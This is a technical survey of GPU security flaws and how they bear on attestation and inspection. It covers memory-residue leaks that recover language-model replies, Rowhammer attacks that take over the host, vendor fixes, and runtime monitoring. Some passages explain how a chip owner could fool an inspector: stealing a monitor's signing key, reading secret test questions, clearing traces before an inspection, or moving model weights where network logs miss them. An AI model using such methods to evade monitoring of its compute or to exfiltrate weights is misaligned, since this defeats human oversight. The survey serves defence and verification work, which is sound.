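The researchers first identified the model. Weights make up roughly half of the data leaked from each layer, or about 80 MB over the 33 layers. The researchers judged this enough to recognise a model whose weights are public. The attacker can then download the complete model instead of stealing it.

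The attacker next waits for the last layer, which scores every token the model knows so that a word can be chosen. The scores come from a single multiplication, s = Wx, where W is a table of weights and x is a list of numbers representing the model's internal state. W takes up about 128 MB, but the attacker already has it from the public copy. The list x takes up only about 4 KB, so it fits entirely in local memory. With both, the attacker can repeat the multiplication on their own computer and get the same scores.

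The listener has to catch a new x for every token, which comes to only 1.2 MB of useful data for a 300-token reply. The researchers could identify each x because it appeared as 4 KB of numbers with zeros on either side, a pattern that almost always matched the last layer.

The reconstructed text was close to the original but had errors. The listener sometimes caught the same token twice, missed one, or mistook other data for the last layer. When it caught a damaged copy of x, it could produce a related word, such as the name of a different technology company. Software that chooses words with some randomness would cause further errors, because the scores show which word was most likely, not which one the user saw.

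The demonstration depended on two favourable conditions. First, the victim used an open-weight model. In this form, the attack fails against a private model because the attacker has no copy of W. Second, the researchers changed the victim's software, llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. Its own routine for this multiplication kept partial results in local memory instead of x. They replaced it with one that stored x there, which they describe as normal practice for fast GPU code. They say a more complicated method would have worked against the original routine, but they did not demonstrate it. The experiment therefore proves that local memory leaked between users, but only makes it likely that an attacker could have read the replies of an unmodified llama.cpp.

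### Leftovers in registers

In *Whispering Pixels*, published the same month, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) found that GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA could start a new program without clearing the registers an earlier one had used. Their attack read the registers directly, whereas the 2013 attack on NVIDIA GPUs had read register contents only after they spilled into main memory, which seldom happens.

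This attack takes more skill than LeftoverLocals. The compilers tested never produced code that read a register before setting it, so the researchers had to edit the compiled program by hand. Attackers also can't choose which core a program runs on, so they have to occupy as many cores as possible to land on the right one.

The amount of data exposed varied by manufacturer. Apple's and Qualcomm's chips exposed the full contents of registers, including intermediate results. On the NVIDIA card, an RTX 2070, the researchers could recover only values that a program had already written to memory, and only 16 of every 32 of those. This was still enough to attack a language model, because the AI frameworks they examined write the result of every layer to memory.

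They targeted GPT-2, an early language model with public weights. Its first step converts each token into a list of 768 numbers that depends only on the token and its position in the text. With 50,257 possible tokens and 1,024 positions, an attacker can calculate all 51,463,168 possible lists in advance. The team matched runs of 16 leaked values against a table of these lists and reconstructed the text without error. Decoding took 22.5 seconds per token, but an attacker can store the leaked values and decode them later. Because a model takes its own output as input, the method can reveal both the prompt and the reply, while the attack on the last layer reveals only the reply.

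Pustelnik and colleagues also used the registers as a covert channel. It carried 413.3 megabits per second on an Apple chip, 240.7 on the NVIDIA card and 19.2 on the Qualcomm phone. At the NVIDIA card's speed, leaking the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 78 minutes, compared with over a year between MIG partitions. The comparison is rough because the register channel ran on a consumer card without partitions.

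### Where each manufacturer stands

| Manufacturer | Leftover local memory | Leftover registers |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Affected; optional clearing mode, off by default | Same optional mode |
| Apple | Affected; A17 and M3 chips have fixes; an M2 laptop still leaked in January 2024 | Affected; working on a fix in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Affected; firmware 2.07 fixes some devices | Affected; working on a fix in January 2024 |
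| Imagination | Some GPUs affected; fixed in driver kit 23.3 of December 2023 | Not tested |
| NVIDIA | Unaffected, according to the company | RTX 2070 affected; working on a fix in January 2024 |
| Arm | Unaffected, according to the company | Not tested |
| Intel | Only zeros in the test; no reply to the researchers | Not tested |

These positions date from the disclosures in early 2024, except for AMD's. NVIDIA's two entries don't contradict each other, because local memory and registers are separate parts of the chip. The company confirmed in September 2023 that LeftoverLocals didn't affect its GPUs, two months after the Berlin team told it about the registers.

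AMD's position matters most for data centres because its Instinct accelerators run large AI models. AMD first promised a fix by March 2024, according to ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses*, and began releasing updates that May. For data-centre chips, AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* lists updates to ROCm, its GPU software platform: version 6.2.4 for the MI300A and MI300X, and version 6.3.1 for the MI210 and MI250.

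These updates add a mode that an administrator has to switch on. It stops different processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. AMD probably combined the two measures because there is no gap in which to clear registers if two users' programs overlap. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, which covers the register flaw as CVE-2024-21969, still described the mode as "not enabled by default" in its revision of 23 February 2026.

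AMD gives no figures for the slowdown, but says that it grows with the number of processes that would otherwise run in parallel, and that the clearing adds a smaller delay. The servers that lose the most speed are therefore the heavily shared ones that most need protection. The fixed software leaves the leak open until someone changes the setting, so a customer who asks only whether the provider has installed the fixed version will get a misleading answer. An attestation report that listed firmware versions but not this setting would have the same gap.

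AMD's bulletin gives reason to doubt that cloud customers are fairly safe, as Trail of Bits thought because providers rarely share GPUs, or share them through virtualisation that physically divides the chip. Virtual machines that use vGPU software take turns on the same cores, so their separation depends on clearing leftover data between turns. AMD lists separate fixes for leaks between virtual machines on the MI210 and MI300X, which suggests that virtualisation alone did not stop the leak there. Sharing isn't especially rare either. Pustelnik and colleagues note that Google's Kubernetes service lets up to 48 tenants share one GPU.

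### Who should do the clearing

A program can protect itself by overwriting its local memory with zeros before it finishes, as Trail of Bits recommended to users whose manufacturer had no fix. Compilers delete writes that seem to have no use, so the programmer has to prevent them from removing the zeroing. Most of the code that uses local memory is also deep inside libraries that the application's author didn't write. A program that crashes never reaches its clean-up, and on NVIDIA's chips, according to Pustelnik and colleagues, clearing registers this way doesn't work. CERT/CC, the US centre that coordinated the disclosure of LeftoverLocals, left the work to vendors, advising developers to use their vendors' latest libraries and users to install updates.

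The driver can clear memory for every program, but the GPU must run each calculation and the wipe that follows it as one uninterruptible step. Mesa, a collection of open-source drivers, already wiped local memory on AMD GPUs with a small separate program that ran after each calculation, but the listener could enter the queue between the two. The RX 7900 XT leaked under Mesa as well as under AMD's own software.

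The operating system could instead refuse programs that read registers before setting them. Pustelnik and colleagues suggest checking each compiled program inside the kernel, but this requires a fast new tool for analysing GPU code. Their alternative, a privileged service that compiles every program itself, would add an entire compiler to the trusted computing base. Browsers already do something similar through WebGPU, the framework that lets web pages use the GPU. WebGPU sets local memory to zero before use, and the listener found nothing there even on vulnerable devices. However, WebGPU's checks slow programs down considerably.

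Clearing local memory in the firmware is the most complete remedy because it covers every program, including hostile ones that an attacker has edited by hand. Only the manufacturer can provide it, since GPUs normally reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature. NVIDIA's and Intel's GPUs appear to clear local memory already, so the overhead seems acceptable in normal use.

### Wiping memory in confidential mode

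Confidential mode leaves data unencrypted inside the GPU because decrypting model weights at every access would slow computation too much (*CloakLM*, 2026). Access rules stop protecting the data once the GPU reassigns the memory, so the old contents must be erased first.

When the driver frees memory in confidential mode, it writes commands to overwrite the pages with zeros, signs the commands, and sends them to SEC2. Gu and colleagues traced this process through the open-source driver. SEC2 does the wiping because it can check the signatures. Outside confidential mode, the ordinary copy engines do it. SEC2 wipes a large block one piece at a time and signals the driver after each piece. After the last piece, it also flushes the chip's caches so that no copies remain there.

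The signals are the weak point because the host could manipulate them. In the worst case, the driver might treat an unfinished wipe as complete and reuse memory that still held old data. Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate this. The next program to get the memory would also be in the same protected virtual machine, because confidential mode assigns whole GPUs.

A different wipe protects the next customer. According to the IBM and Ohio State team's reading of NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 can reset the GPU, delete all session keys and wipe the memory before anything outside can read it. This protection depends on SEC2's firmware rather than on the previous customer's driver, which may have been hostile. The researchers did not test this wipe.

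Both wipes apply to the GPU's main memory. Users who share one protected virtual machine also need the chip to clear local memory and registers between programs. In early 2024, Pustelnik and colleagues found nothing in NVIDIA's published documents on the H100's confidential mode to suggest a defence against register leaks.

### Does residue matter to an inspector?

Leftover data in GPU memory is a loss of confidentiality for a cloud customer, and the attestation report doesn't reveal it. The problem matters much less to an inspector who wants to know what a chip computed, because reading leftover data doesn't change a calculation, switch off a limit or forge a report. An owner who attacks their own chip also gains nothing by reading data that is already theirs.

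This changes if the inspector puts a secret on the owner's chip. The inspector might run a monitoring program there that signs its findings with its own key. If the GPU leaves that key in memory, as older NVIDIA chips left the AES key, the owner can read it and sign false findings. The chip's own Attestation Key is safer, since application programs on the GPU never handle it. The owner could also read secret test questions left in memory and prepare the answers in advance.

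Leftover data also matters if the inspector's rules depend on keeping two workloads apart. An inspector might allow a model to run only inside a locked-down program without network access. If the owner can plant cooperating code in that program, the code could leave the model's weights in registers for a second program on the same GPU to read, and a log of network traffic would not record the transfer.

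Leftover data can also change a program's results if the program reads memory before setting it. Such a program may work for years as long as the memory happens to contain zeros. An attacker who runs a program just before it could choose the values it reads. None of the experiments on LeftoverLocals or registers tried this, but NVIDIA's notice for its 2024 Windows flaw lists disclosure, data tampering and code execution among the possible consequences.

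An inspector could in principle use a listener to recognise which public model a chip had just run, since the first step of the LeftoverLocals attack identified a model from the weights it left in memory. But an owner who expects this can clear the memory or run something harmless before the inspection, so finding no trace of a forbidden model would not show that the chip hadn't run one.

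## Bit flips in GPU memory that break isolation

Leftover data lets an attacker read what another user wrote. Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory row by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, also lets an attacker change data they have no permission to write. In 2025, researchers used it to damage AI models on one NVIDIA workstation card. By August 2026, researchers could use it to take over the host computer from an ordinary GPU program, even with error correction switched on. Nobody has demonstrated Rowhammer on a GPU with the type of memory found in an H100.

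### How hammering flips a bit

The main memory of a computer or GPU is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. The chip has to activate a whole row to read any cell in it.

1. Every cell slowly loses its charge, so the memory refreshes each row regularly. In GDDR6, the type of memory on the cards that researchers have attacked, this happens every 32 milliseconds.
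2. Each activation of a row slightly speeds up the leak in the rows beside it.
3. The attacker's program activates one or two rows as often as it can before the row next to them gets its refresh.
4. If a cell in that neighbouring row loses enough charge in time, its bit flips.

Page tables can't block this attack because the program never accesses the row it damages. Rowhammer has become easier as manufacturers have packed memory cells more tightly. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, cite about 139,000 activations to cause the first bit flip in older DDR3 computer memory and as few as 4,800 in newer LPDDR4 mobile memory.

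Manufacturers responded with a defence called Target Row Refresh. The memory chip detects rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers add decoy rows to make it miss the rows used in the attack.

For a decade, this research focused on CPU memory. GPUs looked harder to attack because NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses share a row, each memory access takes longer, refreshes are more frequent, and the built-in defences are undocumented.

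### From a damaged model to a forged page table

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first bit flips on a separate graphics card. They attacked an RTX A6000, an Ampere workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, and flipped eight bits across four banks. These flips reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. Models store their weights in a format similar to scientific notation, so flipping a bit in the exponent can make a small weight large enough to dominate the rest of the calculation.

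A flipped model weight would be a serious problem for the model's owner, but it gives the attacker no new access, whereas a flipped page-table entry can. Each entry contains the number of the physical page that a program reaches through a given virtual address. If a flip changes that number in one of the attacker's own entries, the same address leads to a different page. If that page happens to hold page tables, the attacker's program can edit them like ordinary data. It can then give itself access to any page in the GPU's memory without flipping another bit.

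Few flips are suitable, because the bit has to lie in the page number, the new page has to be a useful one, and the entry has to sit beside rows that the attacker can hammer. For *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to record where it puts page tables. The driver begins with a block far from users' data, but when that fills up, it takes new blocks from the same pool of memory as the data. An attacker can therefore arrange for page tables to sit next to users' data.

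GPUBreach was one of three attacks on page tables presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Hu and colleagues, who presented GDDRHammer there, hammered the rows on both sides of their target and got an average of 129 flips per bank, compared with GPUHammer's two. They also tested 25 cards from the Ampere and Ada generations and found nearly all the A6000s vulnerable, so the Toronto team's results were not due to a defective card.

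*GeForge*, by a team that included Junpeng Wan of Purdue University, reports the third attack, which gained read and write access to memory with a single bit flip. According to Tom's Hardware, the team flipped 202 bits on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

### From the GPU to the host

A page-table entry also indicates whether its page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. An attacker who can edit entries can therefore point the GPU at the host's main memory, including the operating system's records of which user each program runs as. GDDRHammer and GeForge both took over the host this way.

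Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). With the IOMMU on, the GPU can reach only the parts of main memory that the driver has opened to it.

GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on because it attacked the driver through memory that the IOMMU lets the GPU access. The driver and the GPU exchange messages in shared buffers, which the GPU must be able to write to. Normally only the GSP and the GPU's memory-management hardware write there, and the driver treated the contents as valid. Once the attackers controlled the page tables, their own program could write to the buffers too.

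One value in these buffers gives the number of slots that a message fills. The driver copied that many slots into a fixed-size buffer without checking that they would fit. A false number made the driver write past the end of the buffer, and Lin and colleagues used this error to gain root access. The IOMMU had blocked every address it was supposed to, but it doesn't check whether the data at a permitted address is safe to use.

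The team found dozens of other places where the driver uses data from the GPU without checking it. In some, a check exists only in debugging versions of the driver, not in the version customers install. The exploit worked on drivers from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. That last release fixed the IBM team's flaw in October 2025, but administrators who installed it were still exposed to this exploit.

The driver bugs don't depend on Rowhammer or on a particular card. The researchers confirmed this by simulating bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 data-centre card, neither of which had shown real flips. An attacker who took over the GSP through a firmware bug might therefore use the same driver bugs to reach the host. To fix them, the driver should copy everything it receives from the GPU to a private buffer and check it there before using it. When the team reported the bugs in November 2025,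 NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

These bugs could also let a hostile host attack the driver in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues found the slot count unencrypted in that mode, so if the driver still trusts it, the host could corrupt the driver's memory by changing the count, without any bit flips. This depends on whether the driver verifies the message or its size before copying it. The GPUBreach team lists the effect of confidential mode on its attack as unknown.

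### Stolen keys and an altered library

Before attacking the host, GPUBreach tested what an attacker could do with the GPU's memory alone. The first target was cuPQC, NVIDIA's post-quantum cryptography library, which keeps a secret key in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds during a key exchange. The attacking program took turns on the GPU with the victim and copied the pages where the key was likely to appear. It recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

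A 4.4% success rate is low for stealing one particular key, but a busy server performs the operation constantly and the attacker can wait. This attacker reads the key while it is in use, so clearing it from memory afterwards wouldn't help. An inspector's signing key on the GPU would be at risk for the same reason. The team also copied a language model's weights from a running server.

The second target was cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix operations, which much AI software depends on. The researchers looked for a single branch (an instruction that makes a program jump to another part of its code) whose removal would ruin a model without crashing it. In 24 hours, 1,000 random attempts all failed. A systematic search through 5,436 branches found one in less than two hours.

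Removing that branch reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, which is what random guessing among their 1,000 categories would achieve. The models' running time changed by less than 7%.

The researchers call the attack stealthy because it leaves the weights intact and users can't normally inspect code in GPU memory. But anyone who tested the model on a few familiar pictures would notice that nearly every answer was wrong. A subtler change, such as one that affected only certain inputs, would be harder to notice, but the team aimed for maximum damage.

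This attack never changes the library's file on disk, and the GPU's attestation report doesn't cover GPU programs. An inspector who had approved the model and the library and verified both files could still be looking at output from code they hadn't approved.

### How GPUThor got past error correction

These attacks all failed against error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data and uses them to repair or detect flips. NVIDIA's workstation cards can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. In a textbook code of this type, any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits, so one flip leaves the data closest to its original pattern, and two leave it halfway between valid patterns. With three flips, the data is only one bit away from a wrong pattern, so the hardware flips a fourth bit and returns the wrong data as valid.

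On these cards, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. GPUBreach found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to produce enough flips to overwhelm the memory's error correction. Earlier GPU attacks had hammered decoy rows as much as the rows that cause the flips. The GPU also merges repeated requests for the same data, so requesting a row more often has little effect. The team found a way to avoid the merging and discovered that the memory's defence against hammering acts far less often than earlier researchers had assumed. They could then hammer the important rows 6.6 times as intensively as GPUHammer had.

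| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Main result | Works with ECC on? | Takes over the host with the IOMMU on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined model accuracy | No | No takeover shown |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of GPU and host memory | No | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of GPU memory and the host | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Control of GPU and host memory | No | No |
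| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of GPU memory and the host | Yes | Yes, by one of two routes |

The flip counts come from the GPUThor team, which took the earlier figures from the other teams' papers. It lists 94.8 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, while Hu and colleagues give an average of 129. The headline figure of 23,500 times more flips than GPUHammer compares GPUThor's result on an RTX A5000 (377,552 per GB) with GPUHammer's on an A6000. On the A6000 alone, the increase was about 7,000-fold.

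ECC weakens faster than the number of flips grows. If *F* flips land at random among *N* blocks of memory, about *F*²/2*N* blocks will contain two, so ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many pairs. ECC protects data in blocks of 16 bytes, and four banks of the A6000 contain about 33.6 million blocks. GPUThor caused 57,244 flips in four banks, so chance alone predicts about 49 pairs. The team counted 53. GPUHammer's eight flips in the same amount of memory had only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a pair. ECC stopped the attacks of 2025 and early 2026 because they caused so few flips.

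With ECC off, the team counted 387 double flips and 2 triple flips within single blocks across the four models tested (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

### What happened with ECC switched on

The researchers could test with ECC on only on their own A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the other three cards didn't let customers turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports a takeover with ECC on for all four cards, but the team demonstrated it only on the A6000.

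About a day of hammering per bank produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error across four banks. That is roughly one uncorrectable error an hour, although The Next Web gives one every two hours. Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until somebody resets the card. If a cloud company needs 0.3 hours to restore a machine, the attacker could keep it out of service almost 23% of the time. After nine uncorrectable errors in one bank, which took 18 hours, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy.

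ECC did not prevent a takeover either, and the researchers demonstrated two ways around it. With a double flip, the hardware detects the error, but the GPU's programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them. In that time the attacker's program can use the corrupted page-table entry to reach the host's memory and make itself root. The GPU then crashes, but the attacker keeps root on the host. This route requires the IOMMU to be off. A triple flip doesn't stop the program, so the attacker has time to exploit the driver bugs that GPUBreach uses, which work with the IOMMU on.

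ECC made the attack much slower. Without it, GPUThor took over the A6000's host in 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method. With ECC, finding suitable flips took about four days, and the takeover then took less than two minutes.

The team also assumed that the attacker was the card's only user, because the attack depends on predicting where the driver will place memory. That would be harder on a busy shared card, so a takeover by a co-tenant with ECC on has not been demonstrated. A co-tenant could still crash the card for everyone.

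The silent error is the weakest part of the evidence, because the team found only one. But they searched only four banks, about 1% of the 384 on an A6000, so the card may well have more cells that can fail together in this way.

### NVIDIA's revised advice

In July 2025, NVIDIA told customers to enable ECC to protect themselves, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. That advice is inadequate against GPUThor. NVIDIA planned a new notice for 25 August 2026, the day the researchers published their paper, but The Next Web reports that it came out on 21 August.

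OSG (2026) summarised the notice, number 5873, for the research institutions it supports. NVIDIA now recommends enabling ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and using its data-centre products where customers need greater assurance. It also warns that ECC alone is not a complete defence. The notice has no CVE number, so a security team that searches by CVE would miss it.

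NVIDIA also advises that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. "Substantially limit" is fair, because 26 of the 94 uncorrectable errors were suitable for an attack and all 26 needed the IOMMU to be off. But the silent error led to a takeover with the IOMMU on, so an IOMMU doesn't always block one. That takeover relies on data the driver doesn't check, so NVIDIA could prevent it by correcting the driver. This would protect the host but leave the GPU's memory open to an attacker.

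Customers who rent a GPU can't always follow this advice because they may not control ECC or the host's IOMMU. They may not even know the settings, although the cloud provider can easily check them.

The driver could make all these attacks harder on existing cards by keeping page tables in a separate part of memory, away from rows that users can hammer. Newer hardware could count the activations of every row, use a stronger error-correcting code, or store a cryptographic tag with each page-table entry so that the GPU rejects an altered one. The tags protect most directly against the takeover because the GPU would detect a change regardless of how many bits had flipped.

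An owner-attacker has less use for page-table attacks, because they already control the driver that writes the tables. Bit flips would be more useful to them for altering memory that the driver cannot write, such as the protected region that holds the GSP's firmware. The lock on that region blocks write commands, but hammering could flip bits there without one. The published attacks had other targets, so this is only a possibility. An owner would also have years to search for suitable flips and could turn ECC off where the card allows it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the attestation report would show that ECC was off.

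### What researchers have shown for data-centre memory

All the successful attacks were on cards with GDDR6. Large AI accelerators such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips on top of each other beside the processor. The evidence on HBM comes from two very different kinds of test:

| Memory | What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and 3060 | Bit flips |
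| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, Ada workstation cards and a laptop RTX 3080 | No flips with GPUThor |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips with GPUThor |
| HBM2 | Six memory chips on test boards, without a GPU | Bit flips |
| HBM2 | A30 data-centre GPU | No flips with GPUThor |
| HBM | A100 data-centre GPU | No flips with GPUHammer |

The tests without a GPU show that HBM is not physically immune to bit flips. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) reports tests of six HBM2 chips on boards with FPGAs, reprogrammable hardware that lets researchers control the memory directly. Hammering flipped bits, but some chips, and some parts of the same chip, were much more vulnerable than others. One modern chip had an undocumented defence that tracked rows by how often they had been activated.

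An attacker on a GPU has much less control. Their requests pass through caches and a memory controller that may merge or delay them, and they have to get past the defence without laboratory measuring equipment. No published attack has managed this on HBM. The GPUHammer team found no flips on an A100, according to the project page, and the GPUThor team found none in the 1 GB of memory it tested on an A30. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA also says that the GPUThor patterns caused no flips on the HBM2e devices tested.

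The Next Web repeats a report that GPUThor's takeover can still work on the A100. Lin and colleagues argue only that the A100's error correction also cannot detect triple flips, so an attacker who caused one could exploit it, but they do not report causing any. The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which would make it harder to crash the whole chip for other users.

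HBM3 memory in newer accelerators adds another layer of protection by correcting errors inside the memory chips. TechSpot reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature turn it on automatically. GPUThor predicts that flips of several bits at once could still get through, since researchers have already attacked DDR5, a current type of computer memory, despite similar protection. NVIDIA's 2025 notice listed Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer might affect. None of the teams appears to have published a test of an H100's memory.

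The negative results on HBM deserve some weight, especially as several GDDR6 cards also resisted GPUThor. But GPUThor was designed around the defence in one family of GDDR6 cards, so a different defence may need a different pattern. The A6000 seemed nearly immune in July 2025, when 30 hours of hammering produced eight flips. Thirteen months later, a better pattern produced more than 7,000 times as many on the same model.

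## Whether attesting again reveals a compromise

A customer could not detect most of these attacks by requesting another attestation report from their GPU. The new report would contain the same hashes as the old one, because it describes the code the GPU loaded and not what the GPU has done since.

### Load-time measurement and runtime integrity

A load-time measurement records which code a processor loaded. Runtime integrity means that the processor still executes that code as intended, on data that nobody has tampered with. The measurement can still be correct after runtime integrity is lost.

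In *WarpGuard* (2026), Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, write that existing GPU attestation checks code only when it loads and doesn't guarantee how it runs. A load-time check can also miss changes made to the code after the check and before it runs. Hasan found that earlier designs for protecting Arm's Mali GPUs left this gap open. An H100 closes the gap for its firmware by checking its own copy of the firmware.

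### What a new report adds

The verifier sends a new random number each time, so a valid signature proves that someone with the GPU's key answered just now. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, of Intel and NVIDIA, let policy set how often the GPU is checked, with checks at launch and periodically while the system runs.

Periodic reports can catch changes that involve a restart or a different chip. If a hostile host restarted the GPU with other firmware or swapped it for another GPU, at least one result from NVIDIA's software, such as the firmware version or the chip's identifier, should change. The software also rechecks whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificates, so a chip that passed before can fail later even if it hasn't changed.

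A failed check doesn't prove an attack. Some Hopper GPUs can repair a faulty memory channel, which changes values that the GPU measures. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that drivers before 550.127.05 don't recognise the repair as legitimate, so verification can fail on a chip that nobody has attacked. Operators who often see such failures may start to ignore them.

Someone also has to act on the result. According to NVIDIA's guide to its attestation software, the user or the operator's management software still has to mark a GPU in confidential mode as ready for work after attestation. The guide's example runs the check inside the customer's virtual machine. An attacker who has since taken over that virtual machine controls the program that checks the report and can make it show a pass, so later checks should run on a different machine.

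### The same GPU before and after an attack

The table takes one example of each kind of flaw and assumes that it affects an H100 whose verifier can request an attestation report at any time. Researchers haven't demonstrated all of these attacks on an H100. Answers marked "Inferred" follow from what the attestation report covers, and nobody appears to have tested them by attesting a GPU, attacking it and attesting it again.

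| Example | Would a measured value change? | Who signs the new report? | Could the attacker answer the challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-mode driver flaw (CVE-2025-23280) | No, because the GPU doesn't measure this driver | The GPU | Yes, by passing it to the GPU (inferred) |
| Virtual GPU Manager flaw (CVE-2025-33220) | No, because the manager runs on the host (inferred) | The GPU | Yes, by passing it to the GPU (inferred) |
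| Memory error in the GSP's firmware | No, if the attacker leaves the code unchanged (inferred) | The GPU, possibly under the attacker's control (inferred) | Yes, and perhaps with false contents (inferred) |
| Residue (LeftoverLocals) | No, because reading leftover data changes no firmware (inferred) | The GPU | The attacker doesn't need to, because the GPU answers as usual (inferred) |
| Page-table bit flip (GPUBreach) | No, because the report omits page tables (inferred) | The GPU | The attacker doesn't need to, because the GPU answers as usual (inferred) |

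Unless the attacker has compromised the firmware, they don't need to forge anything. According to the developer's outline in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the driver receives the verifier's request and asks the GSP for signed measurements. An attacker who controls the driver only has to let the request through.

An attack that damages the driver or the GPU's communications may be easier to notice. GPUBreach's takeover of the host corrupts the message queue between the GPU and the driver, and Lin and colleagues report that the GPU then needs a reset. An attestation request made before the reset might get no answer. But GPUs also stop responding for reasons other than attacks, and an attestation report requested after the reset would look normal.

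### When the attacker reaches the signing key

The worst case is a flaw in the code that holds or uses the Attestation Key. Gu and colleagues describe deriving this key as *K* = *f*(*s*, *m*), where *s* is the fused secret and *m* the firmware measurements.

A changed image changes *m* and therefore *K*. NVIDIA's verification software checks that the firmware identifier in the key's certificate matches the report, so modified firmware can't pass as the original. The derivation also limits the damage from a stolen key, because updating the measured firmware gives the chip a new key, and a key stolen from the old version can't be used to sign as the new one. This helps only if the verifier stops accepting the old version.

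The derivation offers no protection when an attacker takes over an unchanged image while it is running, because *m* and *K* stay the same. The consequences then depend on what the attacker can reach:

- An attacker who can only send requests to the signing code gets genuine reports.
- An attacker who can choose what the code signs can put any hashes in the report. The chip's extend-only registers would still hold the true values, but the verifier wouldn't see them.
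- An attacker who copies *K* can answer challenges from any computer while the GPU runs something else. The random number then proves nothing about the GPU.
- An attacker who reads *s* and knows how the derivation works could calculate *K* for any firmware version, including later ones.

A reset doesn't replace a stolen key, because the same secret and firmware produce the same key again. There is no public record of anyone extracting the secret or the key from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Researchers have forged attestation reports for protected virtual machines by tapping the CPU's memory bus. This attack requires physical access but no flaw in the GPU.

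### Resetting the GPU before each report

A reset restarts the GPU from its read-only code, so the measurements in the next report are seconds old instead of months old. It also removes an intruder who exists only in the GPU's running firmware or page tables. But it doesn't show that the intruder was there, and it may destroy the evidence. The flaw remains, and an attacker who controls the host can exploit it again as soon as the report is complete.

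The wipe took about a second in the 2019 tests on a TITAN X. On an AI server, the interruption probably lasts longer, because the operator has to reload the model, set up the encrypted session again and resume any training from the last saved copy. Some cloud companies also don't let customers reset a GPU from inside a virtual machine.

A remote verifier would have trouble confirming that the reset took place. NVIDIA's list of results includes neither the time of the last start nor a count of restarts, and the signing key stays the same after a reset. A customer inside the virtual machine would notice the reset because the session keys would stop working. NVIDIA could help remote verifiers by adding a restart counter to the signed report.

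### Watching a GPU program as it runs

WarpGuard measures behaviour instead of files. Before a GPU program runs, WarpGuard maps every jump its code allows. It also lists which GPU programs the application may start from each point in its own code, and with how many threads. During the run, added logging code records the path each program takes, and a verifier compares the record with the map. GPU threads run in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together, so one thread can log for the whole group.

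The team tested this on a known attack in which an overflow inside a GPU program overwrites a return address and makes the program run the wrong function. The attack leaves the program's file unchanged, so a hash taken at load time remains correct, but the verifier detected the forbidden jump.

Logging every function call slowed eight AI models by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and logging every block of instructions slowed them by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Even a factor of 1.9 would cut a data centre's output by almost half. The test machine was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, so the figures for an H100 could be different. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code. CPUs have built-in tracing hardware that does similar work and slows programs by less than 5%, but NVIDIA offers no public equivalent for GPUs. Lindenmeier and colleagues propose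 adding one.

The prototype keeps its logs in GPU memory, where a hijacked program could overwrite them before the CPU collects them. It has no map prepared in advance for programs that AI frameworks generate at run time. It might also miss GPUBreach's attack on the matrix library, which removed one branch. If that branch was conditional, the altered program would take one of the two paths that the map allows.

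*ShadowScope* (2025) uses side-channel signals to compare a GPU program's behaviour with a reference from known good runs. Attackers use the same kind of signal to identify a neighbour's model. If an attacker only reads a program's memory, the program would probably look normal, since the attacker changes nothing in it.

### Checking a GPU without its built-in key

In *SAGE* (2022), Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues avoid the fused secret altogether, so a stolen Attestation Key wouldn't help an attacker. The method relies on time:

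1. A verifier in a protected area of the host's CPU sends random challenges to a small checking program on the GPU.
2. The program calculates a checksum of its own code, using every core and almost every register so that the GPU has no spare capacity.
3. The verifier calculates the same checksum and measures how long the GPU took. Altered code should give either a wrong answer or a late one.
4. If the answer is right and on time, the checking program hashes the customer's GPU program, agrees a key with the verifier and starts the work.

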